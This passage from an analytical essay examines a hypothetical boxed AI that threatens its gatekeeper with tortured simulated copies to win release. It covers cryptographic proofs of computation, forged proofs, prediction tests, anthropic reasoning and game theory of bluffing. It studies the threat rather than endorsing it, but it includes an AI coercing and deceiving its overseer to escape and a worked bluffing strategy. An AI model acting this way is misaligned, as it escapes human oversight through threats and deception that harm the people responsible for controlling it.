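| FlashProve: 400-billion-parameter model, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 223 seconds | 71 to 93 times | Solberg, Song |
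| VeriLoRA: one fine-tuning step, models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 122 to 249 seconds | About 1,000 times | Xia and colleagues |

These systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a prompt, and the model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply. Both prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the order in which a chip adds numbers. The most likely next token differs between Sable's integer version and the original model at 13.7% of positions in a test text. To prove this way that it had run a copy of Dave, the AI would have to run an integer version of the emulation.

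### What it would cost to prove one copy

Suppose a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so running it for five minutes takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. If proving a computation takes 100,000 times as many operations as running it, the proof takes 3 × 10²² operations. This would occupy the 100,000-GPU cluster, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, for five minutes. The cluster could instead have run 100,000 copies in that time.

With Sable's overhead of about 90, the proof would take only 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The cluster could finish it in about a quarter of a second and the eight-GPU server in 56 minutes. The AI could instead use that computation to run 90 other copies.

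However, Sable's overhead is for a language model, which spends much of its time multiplying matrices. Xia and colleagues point out that sumcheck handles matrix multiplication efficiently. A brain emulation spends most of its time finding scattered synapses and doing a little arithmetic on each, so proving that one was run would probably add more overhead relative to running it.

We can roughly estimate the proving time by assuming that each spike that reaches a synapse adds one lookup to the proof and that nothing else affects the time. One of Sable's proofs, for 16,384 tokens, contains 720 billion lookups and takes 397.5 seconds, including all its other work, or about 1.8 billion lookups a second. If each of Dave's 100 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, they receive 3 × 10¹⁶ spikes in five minutes. Proving them would take about 17 million GPU-seconds, which is about 24 days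 on the server or just under three minutes on the cluster.

Running the copy takes 300 GPU-seconds at full speed, so this overhead is about 55,000, not far from the 100,000 assumed at first. If the emulation used only 1% of the processors' capacity, as CerebroSim did, running it would take 100 times as long. The overhead would then drop to about 550, but the proof would take just as much computation.

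The estimate leaves out the work of committing to Dave's synapses. The AI could do this once and reuse the commitment for every copy that starts from the same state, as proof systems for language models do with fixed weights. The AI would also need a lot of memory. Sable's prover ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried a sequence of 32,000 tokens, even though the prover processes the model layer by layer and recomputes values instead of storing them all. An AI that used the same method would have to rerun parts of Dave's five minutes to produce the proof.

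### Proving many runs by sampling

The AI could prove a random sample of the million runs instead of all of them. It would first commit to the full record of each run, combine the commitments into one Merkle tree, and send Dave the final fingerprint. Dave would then choose k runs at random and ask for proofs of those. If a share d of the runs is fake, the chance that his sample includes at least one fake is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. If 5% of the runs are fake and he samples 60, that chance is about 95%.

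At an overhead of 90, sixty proofs take as much compute as 5,400 runs, only about half a percent of the compute for the million runs. At an overhead of 55,000, they take as much as 3.3 million runs, so the AI would use more than three times as much compute on the proofs as on the copies themselves.

But a threatener doesn't need to show that 95% of the copies are genuine. If half of a million copies are fake, the target still has a credence of 500,000/500,001 that they are a copy, assuming that all the genuine ones match. Five proofs would have about a 97% chance of exposing a claim that was at least half false. Even with an overhead of 55,000 times, they would take about as much computation as 275,000 runs. Proving that a single copy was run could be enough, since it would give the target a credence of 1/2 that they are a copy.

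Dave must choose the sample himself, after the AI has committed to the runs. If the sample depended only on a fingerprint of the AI's own data, an AI that had faked 5% of the runs could keep making small changes to its commitment until the sample contained no fakes. With 60 samples, this would take about 22 attempts on average. Song's system for sampling a language model's computation doesn't need a verifier to choose the sample, so its security calculation assumes a cheater could make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. To keep the chance of successful cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ when at least half the work is bad, it uses 105 samples from each of three groups. By the same arithmetic, catching an AI that had faked 5% of the runs would take about 1,400 samples.

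Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also use sampling to avoid proving all of a model's work. Sampling a few steps within each copy's run might reduce the amount of proving further, but a copy could be faked for only the few seconds that matter out of the five minutes. Song's system has a similar limit, because at its default setting a provider can skip just under half of the work and still pass.

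### Counting the runs

A proof that a result is correct doesn't show how many times the computation was run. The AI could run one copy, keep the record and use it in a million proofs. Song makes a related point about language models, that a proof shows the prover has a valid record but not which GPU produced it. The AI could also have computed the record weeks earlier or received it from another machine.

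Some proofs do not even show that the prover did the work once. Xia and colleagues describe a training audit called *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which can certify that a model achieves a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. The amount of computation the audit needs doesn't depend on how many training steps the model had, and someone who had copied the finished model could presumably pass too.

To prove that it did N different runs, the AI could number them and use each number to generate that copy's random noise. Every record would then be different, and Dave could check a sample to confirm that most of them existed when the AI made its commitment. To check that the runs were also recent, Dave could supply a random number for the AI to include in the noise, because the AI could not have used the number before he sent it. But copies with different noise can't share computation, so the AI would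 have to compute every run in full. Whether identical runs would have counted separately anyway is a philosophical question that Dave couldn't settle by checking a certificate.

Proofs of work show that somebody used computing power. In Bitcoin's version, a prover must find a number that, when hashed together with a given message, produces an output starting with a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected number of attempts, while checking an answer takes only one hash. A boxed AI could use such puzzles to show that it had powerful hardware, but it couldn't use the same computing power to run copies of Dave.

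Proofs of storage show that a prover still holds some data. The verifier keeps only the final fingerprint of a Merkle tree and asks for random blocks of the data. If the AI had deleted 5% of its data on Dave's brain, 60 requests would probably reveal this. But the AI could hold the data without ever running it, and it could use a single stored brain to answer requests about a million supposed copies.

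Proofs of replication, which the storage network Filecoin uses, address that last problem. The prover encodes each replica differently, using a process so slow that it can't recreate a missing one in time to answer a request. These proofs could show that the AI had room for several complete copies, but not that it was running them. They would also waste the AI's memory, because the replicas couldn't share their synapses, so the cluster could hold only 20 of them.

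### Cheaper evidence

Trusted hardware offers another kind of evidence, called attestation, which takes much less computation to produce. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it loads and signs the fingerprint with the key, and anyone can check the signature. If the program also counted its own runs, the chip could sign the total, which would give Dave evidence of the number of runs with little computation beyond the runs themselves.

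But he would have to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2018 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX system with Foreshadow, an attack that needs only software. In 2025 another group extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with TEE.fail, an inexpensive device attached to a server's memory. Anyone with an attestation key can sign reports about programs that never ran. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation on Nvidia's H100 is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A confined AI cannot attach a device to its own server, so it would need a software attack, while a criminal group that owned its machines could use either kind.

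Dave's colleagues could instead re-run a sample of the copies. A second eight-GPU server at full speed would take about 38 minutes to do 60 five-minute runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than the 56 minutes for one proof at Sable's overhead. But they would need all the data, and software that produces exactly the same result on both machines. Otherwise, tiny rounding differences could grow until the two simulated Daves had different thoughts. *TOPLOC* checks language models by comparing compact fingerprints of their internal activity, and it allows for small differences, but it isn't designed for a brain whose activity may diverge completely.

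If emulations have experiences, people who check the threat by re-running the computation would create sixty more copies of Dave. A succinct proof lets them check without running the emulation themselves, though the AI may have to repeat some of the emulation.

Two independent machines that held the data could check each other through a method called refereed delegation. If they disagreed about the result, a referee could ask both for their state halfway through, then keep halving the stretch in which they first differed. For a run of 3 × 10¹⁷ steps, 59 rounds would narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the referee could check by hand. The method works only if at least one machine is honest. Dave can't use it because only one AI is making the claim, and no honest rival has a scan of his brain.

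Merbaum and colleagues' system, Maverick, adds almost no work for the prover. A server does a language model's matrix multiplications, while the user's computer checks them and does the remaining calculations. With Maverick, a laptop can generate 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve, which was built for the same model, takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token on an H100. But in a brain emulation, Dave's computer would have to update 86 billion neurons every simulated millisecond. At four operations per update, doing this in real time would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, far more than a laptop can do.

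The operators of a boxed AI could also pause the machine and examine its memory. They might not recognise an emulation, especially if the AI had encrypted it, but they could count the drives to check whether the server could store even one copy's synapses.

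## Proving that the computation is a copy of you

A valid certificate would convince Dave that the AI had run some program, P, but not that P was a copy of him, that P could feel anything, or that P would be punished for refusing.

A certificate can mislead people even when its cryptography works. In 2026 Google announced a design for a quantum circuit that could help break widely used encryption keys in minutes. Google kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about it. The proof covered a program that ran the hidden circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used.

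Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security firm forged a proof of a better result two weeks later. Its circuit performed almost six million of the most resource-intensive operations, but the program counted none because the firm labelled them with an invalid code that bypassed the counter. A second flaw let the circuit erase data in a way that no quantum circuit can. Google's original verifier accepted the forgery, which was indistinguishable from a genuine proof. Google has since fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims still stand.

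The program in the forged proof did run and give that output, but it didn't measure what its programmers thought it did. They made this mistake even though they had an exact definition of what they wanted to measure, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a copy of Dave.

### Identity, experience and punishment

To show that P is a copy of Dave, the AI could start by proving where P's data came from. If a hospital had scanned Dave's brain and signed the files, the AI could prove that P used those files. But that wouldn't show that the AI had turned them into a working model of him.

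Dave could also question P about his past. The AI would first commit to P, so it couldn't alter the program later, and then prove what P answered. If a behavioural model had one chance in a thousand of guessing the name of Dave's imaginary childhood friend, a correct answer would favour a copy over such a model by almost a thousand to one. Dave would have to be sure the AI hadn't read the name in some old message.

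Even then, P might be a fake. A language model could write the answers while a network of 86 billion simulated neurons ran alongside it without affecting them. The certificate would accurately show an enormous computation and a correct answer. To detect this, Dave could pick some of the neurons at random and ask the AI to prove what P answers when they are switched off. If the answers never change, however many neurons he picks, the network probably plays no part in producing them.

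Such tests could also give Dave some evidence about whether P has experiences, if he thinks the right causal organisation is enough for experience. They wouldn't help if he thinks experience depends on living tissue or on the physical layout of the hardware. Any machine could produce the same mathematical record, so a certificate can't show what the machine is made of.

To show that refusing leads to punishment, the AI could publish the part of the program that reads P's decision and determines what happens next. Dave could then see what the program would do if it kept running, but the AI could still stop it. A certificate proves what a computer has already done, so it can't commit the AI to any future action.

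The AI could get around this by finishing the punishment first. It would have to predict the whole conversation correctly, run the copies through it, punish those who refused, and only then approach Dave with a certificate covering all of these steps. Dave could then wonder whether he was in one of those earlier runs, and he would no longer have to guess whether the AI would carry out its threat.

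### A test by prediction

The most practical way to test P through a terminal is to see whether it can predict what Dave will do. A hypothetical test might work like this:

1. Dave's colleagues write a question with two possible answers, such as which of two unfamiliar poems he prefers.
2. The AI puts the question to P and sends Dave a commitment to P's answer. The commitment is a fingerprint of the answer combined with a long random number. Without the random number, Dave could compute the fingerprints of both possible answers and see which one matched.
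3. Dave gives his own answer.
4. The AI reveals its prediction and the random number, and Dave checks them against the fingerprint.

The commitment stops the AI from changing its prediction after it sees Dave's answer, and stops Dave from contradicting a prediction he has already seen. The AI must also prove that the prediction came from P. Otherwise it could use a behavioural model that needs little compute for the predictions and an unrelated program for the certificate.

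Even a good copy's thoughts can drift from Dave's, so suppose a faithful copy would predict 95% of his choices, while a behavioural model that takes little compute would predict 80%. Each correct prediction favours the copy by 0.95/0.8, or 1.1875 to 1. Twenty in a row favour it by 1.1875²⁰, or about 31 to 1. But a faithful copy has only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. With one mistake the odds fall to about 6.5 to 1, and with two they fall to about 1.4 to 1.

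Dave also has to consider how likely a copy was before the test. If he thought a behavioural model was a thousand times more likely than a copy, because nobody has scanned his brain, twenty correct predictions would raise his credence in a copy to only about 3%. Even if the AI did have a faithful copy, it would need about 74 questions, on average, to bring him to even odds. The AI might be trying the same test on other gatekeepers. A behavioural model would get a perfect score about once in every 87 attempts, and the gatekeeper who saw that score might not know about the other attempts.

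The result depends heavily on how Dave makes his choices.

| How Dave chooses | Copy's accuracy | Behavioural model's accuracy | Odds in favour of a copy after 20 correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ordinary preference | 95% | 80% | 31 to 1 |
| By ordinary preference, against a better model | 95% | 90% | 3 to 1 |
| By private memories | 95% | 50% | About 376,000 to 1 |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |

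Dave could base his choices on private memories. For example, he could pick the first answer whenever an obscure neighbour's surname had an even number of letters, using a different neighbour each time. A copy that shared his memories could follow the same rule, while a model without them would have to guess. This would be an excellent test, but it needs Dave's cooperation. If he would rather not be convinced, he can choose by tossing a coin. A perfect copy of his brain could predict the toss no better than a crude model could, so he would learn nothing about P from the test.

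If the AI did predict twenty tosses in a row, Dave should suspect that it controls the coin, as it would if he were a copy in a simulated office. The chance of predicting them all by luck is about one in a million. The AI would have reason not to let its copies see it predict every toss, because Dave could then tell that he wasn't a copy as soon as it got one wrong.

However Dave chooses, the test measures only how well P predicts him. An emulation that reproduced his brain's workings without feeling anything would predict him just as well as one that shared his feelings. A successful test should therefore raise his credence that P matches him, but not c, his credence that such copies have experiences.

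### When the laptop is part of the simulation

If Dave is a copy, the AI controls the laptop on which he checks the certificate, any second laptop he borrows, and any colleague he asks for help. It can make the screen show "valid" without checking anything. Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the letter to Dr. Evil and Dup is true.

A copy can't always see the same certificate as the original, because no certificate can cover the moment when a copy reads it. A certificate depends on a fingerprint of the whole run, so if the copy read the certificate during that run, the AI would have to compute the fingerprint from data that already included the certificate. The AI could prove only the first four minutes, show that certificate to Dave and the copies, and let the copies continue, but this would prove nothing about the minute in which they decide. To prove complete runs, it would have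 to show the copies something else that looked valid.

Dave can use the certificate without knowing whether he is the original. If he is the original, his laptop is real, so the proof is sound and copies exist. If he is a copy, then copies exist because he is one. Either way, copies exist, and he has to take seriously the possibility that he is one of them.

Thomas proves a result that can be used to quantify this argument. Suppose you think that, if you aren't simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody like you is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. Thomas shows that your odds of being simulated should be at least 10 to 1. He assumes that if you knew the ratio and nothing else relevant, your odds would equal it, and that the rest of your evidence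 makes little difference.

The 10% in this example is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose Dave starts with a credence of 10% that the AI has made 100 copies of him. If he supposes that he is the original, that credence falls to about 0.1%, because if the copies existed he would probably have been one of them. The expected ratio of copies to originals is then only 0.11, so his odds of being a copy are about 1 to 9. But Dave can use a certificate as evidence while supposing that he is the original, since on that supposition the laptop is real, so he doesn't first have to find out whether he is a copy.

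*On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch 2012) objects to reasoning of this kind. Suppose that in Bostrom's junk DNA example you hear that 60% of people are carriers, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch doubts that your credence in being a carrier has to be at least 60%, because if you are a carrier, the figure may be wrong. Similarly, he thinks a simulated person could be confident only that it is possible to run at least one simulation. If Dave is a copy, the AI could have made up the million copies in its certificate.

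Thomas's result avoids part of this difficulty because it depends only on how many copies Dave should expect if he is the original. Birch accepts that someone with a perfect duplicate might reasonably doubt who they are and still trust their beliefs about the world. But he warns that any known difference between the person and the duplicate weakens this trust. If you might be either a person or a brain in a vat whose experiences match that person's except for the colour of bananas, you can't be sure what colour bananas are.

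For Dave, the known difference might be the certificate itself. He can't simply believe that the certificate on his screen is valid, but he can believe that it is valid if he is the original, and the argument from the two cases needs only that. Birch and Thomas write about simulations in general, so applying their work to Dave's certificate goes beyond what either argues.

### How the original could be fooled

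The argument from the two cases assumes that if Dave is the original, a valid certificate means that copies exist. But his laptop might show "valid" even if the AI's claim were false. Let e be the chance of that, and let q be his credence in the claim before he sees the certificate. If the laptop would certainly show "valid" were the claim true, then seeing the word should raise his credence to q/(q + (1 − q)e).

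If q is 1% and e is one in a thousand, his credence rises to about 91%. If e is one in ten, it rises only to about 9%. In either case, his credence in being a copy can't exceed that figure, however many copies the AI claims to have made.

The most likely error is that P isn't a copy. The AI could run a large but meaningless network and produce a sound proof that it had done so. If Dave thinks there's an even chance that a lying AI could do this, e is at least a half, and the certificate raises his credence from 1% to only about 2%. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because what the proof shows would be true. The AI would need to use memory questions, predictions or the origin of its data to convince him that P was a copy.

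Somebody might also have tampered with Dave's laptop. The certificate could be used to attack it, since it is a large file that the AI wrote and the laptop must read. Trail of Bits exploited this kind of weakness in Google's program, which accepted the hidden circuit's data without checking that it was well formed. Dave could check the certificate on a disconnected machine, using several verifiers written by different people. This would make e smaller if he is the original, though it would achieve nothing if he is a copy.

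The mathematics behind the certificate could also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster.

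These results don't break the proofs Dave would rely on. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack on AES works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and is still impractical. Poseidon is more relevant, because many proof systems use it to compute their fingerprints. Anthropic reports that attacks on it improved less than tenfold. Even a tenfold improvement would only reduce an attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ operations to one needing about 2⁹⁷. In *Top Gun*, Sanso and Vitto (2026) present a new attack on Poseidon but write that its recommended settings remain secure.

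Even so, Dave has more reason to worry than a visitor checking a bank's website, because the party trying to convince him may be better at finding such weaknesses than anyone who has reviewed the system. He also might not learn about a weakness in time. The model took about a week to find its attack on AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

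Programming mistakes are a more immediate danger than broken mathematics. In May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the proofs that protect Orchard, a private payment system within the cryptocurrency Zcash. He found a missing constraint that let false inputs pass a check, and wrote a program that could create unlimited counterfeit coins. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw had been there for four years. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, who wrote it, think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, but cryptography can't show whether anyone did.

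Researchers found similar flaws elsewhere in 2026. Axiom forged proofs of false statements, and the unmodified verifiers of a system called stwo-cairo accepted them. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes how an AI auditor found a serious bug in a software library for another system, OpenVM. The bug affected only programs that used the library, and the proving system itself was sound. Trail of Bits writes that zero-knowledge systems "redistribute" trust rather than eliminate it. Dave therefore needs the mathematics, the verifier, the libraries and P itself all to be free of such errors.

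He could ask for proofs from three systems with different designs. If a false claim had one chance in a hundred of passing each, and the systems failed independently, it would have one chance in a million of passing all three. But they might not fail independently, because an AI that can break one system may well be able to break the others. Extra proofs also wouldn't help if the proofs were sound but the program they described wasn't a copy.

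### How evidence can backfire

The AI takes a risk whenever it gives Dave more evidence, because he can check each new detail. Suppose it describes one of his memories to show that it has copied him. Suppose also that a faithful copy would get such a detail right 98% of the time, and a behavioural model would get it right half the time. A correct detail then raises the odds that the AI has a copy rather than a model by a factor of about two, but a mistake lowers them by a factor of 25. The AI would need about five correct details to make up for one error.

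Publishing technical details carries the same risk. If the AI publishes P's code, experts can look for a language model hidden behind a network that is only for show. Trail of Bits found the flaws in Google's program only because Google had released it with clear documentation. The AI could keep its methods secret with a zero-knowledge proof, but Dave would have less reason to believe that P was a copy of him.

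A certificate can help Dave distinguish himself from the copies. Suppose he reads out the first twelve digits of its fingerprint. Any copy whose complete run the certificate covers must have seen different digits, because the AI couldn't have known the real ones until that run was over. Dave's experience is then distinguishable from theirs, so Elga's principle doesn't apply. The AI would have to use the broader principle that Bostrom defends with junk DNA and argue that the digits are as irrelevant as a random thought. That argument is plausible if each copy saw its own random digits. But if the AI showed every copy the same twelve digits and Dave learned what they were, he could rule out being any of them.

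Evidence of the AI's abilities can backfire too. An AI that shows it understands brains well enough to emulate one makes its claim more plausible, but also shows that it may be clever enough to forge a certificate. Suppose an impressive demonstration raises q from 1% to 10% and e from one in a thousand to one in ten. A valid certificate would then leave Dave with a credence of about 53% in the AI's claim, compared with 91% without the demonstration.

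## Bluffing and belief in unproved claims

Producing evidence takes a lot of resources and can backfire, so the boxed AI might tell Dave that it is running copies of him and offer no proof. How much he should believe this depends partly on whether the AI would gain anything by actually running the copies.

### Why a threatener would bluff

Suppose the AI has decided to make the threat. It can run the copies first, which lowers its payoff by k, or send the same message without running them. Let V be what the AI gains if Dave lets it out. The table shows the AI's payoff in each case.

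| | Dave opens the box | Dave refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the copies and send the message | V − k | −k |
| Only send the message | V | 0 |

If Dave can't check the message, he will respond to it the same way whether or not it is true. The copies can't open the real box, and they don't affect what the real Dave reads, so running them costs the AI k whatever he decides. An AI that wanted copies only for the threat would do better to bluff, even if k were only the $7,100 of electricity estimated earlier for a million five-minute copies.

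Suppose that before the message arrived, Dave thought there was one chance in a thousand that the AI was running copies of him. If an AI without copies would certainly send the same message, reading it shouldn't change his estimate. If such an AI would send it only half the time, his estimate should rise to about one in 500.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, when the receiver's action affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only roughly where the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to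 match it, and the sender wants the receiver to overshoot by b. If b is 0.1, the receiver can believe the sender about whether the truth is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. If b is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

The AI's and Dave's interests differ more than that, because the AI wants the box open whether or not the copies exist. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers the same one of two actions, no equilibrium is informative. If some wording made Dave more likely to open the box, an AI without copies would use it too.

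There are exceptions when the receiver has more options. A seller who always wants a sale can still be believable about which of two products is better, if the seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes. In Wolitzky's example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. But Dave can only open the box or leave it shut, and the AI cares which he does.

### Carrying out the punishment

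In *An Essay on Bargaining* and related chapters, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who says they will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because they would want to call anyway. Someone making a threat says they will do something they would rather not do when the time comes. The threat works only if they can show that they will have a reason to do it, or no choice.

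Torturing copies after a refusal fits Schelling's description of a threat, since by then the torture gains the AI nothing. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to undo it, but that the threatener may be unable to back down without losing credibility. The AI can back down without this loss, since it can stop the program without anyone outside noticing.

That secrecy weakens the threat in advance. Schelling argues that the effect of a punishment must be easy to see. In his example from 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't yet decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have told whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan seemed implausible. Similarly, the real Dave will never see what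 happens to a copy.

The AI also needs Dave to believe its promise to spare the copies who comply. Schelling points out that spies won't give themselves up just because the authorities threaten to hunt them relentlessly; they also need immunity if they come forward. Once the AI is free, it has nothing to gain by keeping its promise, although sparing the copies would take less computation than torturing them.

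Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are persuasive in themselves, some have to be made persuasive, and others "are bound to look like bluffs". A duplication threat will look like a bluff unless Dave can see why the threatener would run copies and punish them.

### Motives for running the copies anyway

A threatener who expects to make many threats might run the copies to protect its reputation. Schelling quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who carried treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound himself and finally kill himself. The bards were known to carry out such threats, and the robbers usually gave way.

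Robbers could see whether a bard kept his word, but a real person who refuses an AI's demand will report that nothing happened, whether or not a million copies suffered. Refusals therefore can't give the AI a reputation for honesty or for bluffing unless it publishes proof each time. A boxed AI may also have no use for a reputation, since its operators might erase it after the first threat.

Schelling suggests making a threat more believable by dividing it into small steps and carrying out the first few as lessons. This would backfire when the threat is to harm copies. If the AI gave every copy a mild electric shock to show it was serious, the real Dave would notice he had felt nothing and conclude that he was the original.

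The AI could instead try to show Dave its code. If he could confirm that the program runs the copies before speaking and punishes those who refuse, an AI that didn't run them would no longer get the same response. Running the copies would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of surrender by more than k/V.

Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with cases where senders can commit to a policy about what they will say. A sender who can do this often does better, and needn't be completely honest. Suppose Dave thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has the data to copy him, and would open the box if he thought it at least 50% likely that copies existed. The AI's code could make it run copies and threaten him whenever it has the data, and bluff one ninth of the time when it doesn't. It would then make the threat 20% of the time, and half of those threats would be true. Dave would give in every time,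 twice as often as if the AI never bluffed.

But Dave would have to know that the AI was running the code he was reading, and he would have to understand it. Much of a modern AI consists of billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read like an ordinary program. Besides, operators who could read a boxed AI's plan to torture people could switch it off before it started, so readable code would be more useful to an AI that was already free.

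An AI might also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and perfectly verifiable messages as the two ends of a range. Let L be how much the AI minds lying, on the same scale as V and k. If L is greater than k, an AI that can make copies will run them rather than lie about them.

An AI that can't make copies has to choose between lying and keeping quiet. Suppose V is 100, k is 1 and L is 10. Lying is then worthwhile if Dave gives in more than one time in ten. If he trusted AIs not to lie and so gave in every time, those that couldn't make copies would start lying to him. L would have to be at least 100 for lying never to be worthwhile.

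For the threat to be credible, the AI must also be willing to spend the resources the punishment requires rather than break its word. An hour of torture takes far less computation than a thousand years of it, so it is a more believable threat. According to Schelling, a threat is "too large" only if its size makes it less credible.

Schelling also mentions giving the job of punishing to sadists, who will want to do it when the time comes. The AI could build a second program whose only goal was to punish refusals. But it would have to show Dave the program, or at least convince him that it existed. An AI with neither scruples nor such a program could easily claim to have both.

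The AI's most plausible motive for running copies of Dave is to find out what to say to him, not to make the threat true. If running them improved its chances of persuading him enough to justify the computing power, the copies would exist whether or not he believed in them.

Rehearsals don't require many copies, though. Suppose one in a hundred possible messages would persuade Dave, and the AI tests them one at a time on accurate copies. It has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 tests and a 99% chance within about 460, so it would have little use for a million copies. Most of the copies would also read different messages from the one on Dave's screen. If only one copy read his message, he could be at most 50% confident of being a copy, or up to 20/21 confident if the AI ran the successful test 20 times to make sure.

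But the AI has no reason to torture anyone in a rehearsal. Once a copy refuses, the AI has learned what it needed and can test the next message. It might not need copies at all, since a behavioural model could be good enough for choosing words. The planning motive should therefore raise Dave's credence that copies exist much more than his credence that refusing leads to punishment.

### Two ways to combine the doubts

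Dave may doubt both that the claim is true and that such copies would be conscious. If these doubts are independent, his credence that conscious copies exist is h = q × c, where q is his credence in the claim and c is his credence that the copies would be conscious. The AI says there are N copies, of which a share f match his state. Dave can use these numbers in two main ways to calculate his credence that he is a copy.

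Under what we can call the ceiling rule, Dave first uses his evidence about the world to settle on h, then divides that credence equally among the people he might be if the copies exist. His credence in being a copy is h × Nf/(1 + Nf), which never exceeds h. The earlier calculations for doubts about experience used this rule.

Under the headcount rule, he also weights each possibility by the number of people it contains who are in his state. That number is 1 + Nf if the copies exist and 1 if they don't, so the weights are h(1 + Nf) and 1 − h. The copies' share of the total weight is hNf/(1 + hNf).

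The table compares the two rules and shows how many times worse than surrender the punishment must be to make a selfish Dave give in, again assuming that a copy who complies loses nothing.

| h | Matching copies, Nf | Credence in being a copy (ceiling) | Punishment needed (ceiling) | Credence in being a copy (headcount) | Punishment needed (headcount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 19 times | 0.09 | 10 times |
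| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.5 | Equal |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.001 | 999 times | 0.999 | A thousandth |
| One in a billion | 1 million | One in a billion | A billion times | 0.001 | 1,000 times |
| One in a billion | 1 trillion | One in a billion | A billion times | 0.999 | A thousandth |

The rules give nearly the same necessary punishment for a single copy, but their results differ by a factor of about a million when there are a million copies and h is 0.001.

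### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have argued about these rules mainly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty always knew that she would wake and seems to have learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. The ceiling rule gives the halfers' answer and the headcount rule gives the thirders'.

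Elga is a thirder, while the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz supports the halfers. Schwarz treats tails as splitting Beauty's Sunday state of mind into two later ones, and writes that all the accounts he knows for updating beliefs in such a split lead to 1/2. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), Bostrom describes opinion as divided between the two camps, rejects both positions and proposes a hybrid.

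Peter Lewis (2010) writes in *Credence and self-location* that all sides of the debate think thirders must give up or modify two principles that philosophers would like to keep. These are Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence, and Reflection, which roughly requires your present credences to agree with the ones you expect to have later. Halfers must give up a third, the Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known chances. Lewis tries to keep all three. He argues that Beauty should give heads a credence of 1/2 but give "heads, and it is Monday" only 1/3, even though she knows that if the coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday.

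Halfers face the same difficulty as in Aaronson's puzzle of the blue and white rooms, and it is clearer if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Suppose the AI will toss a fair coin tonight and, if it lands tails, make a million copies of Dave as he is now. Under the ceiling rule, if Dave found out that he was the original, he should put the odds at about a million to one in favor of heads. It seems absurd that he could predict a fair coin toss by learning that he is the original.

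Under the headcount rule, he would be almost certain of tails before he learned that he was the original, and 50% confident of heads afterward.

### What Elga's principle leaves open

Elga's indifference principle doesn't settle the dispute, because both rules satisfy it. The principle requires Dave to divide his credence equally among the people in his state within one possible world. The rules differ over how much credence to give the world with copies.

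The headcount rule takes h into account, so it also differs from the claim Elga calls absurd, that all indistinguishable predicaments in all possible worlds deserve equal credence. With one Dave in the world without copies and N + 1 in the world with them, that claim would make Dave's credence in being a copy N/(N + 2), however unlikely the copies were.

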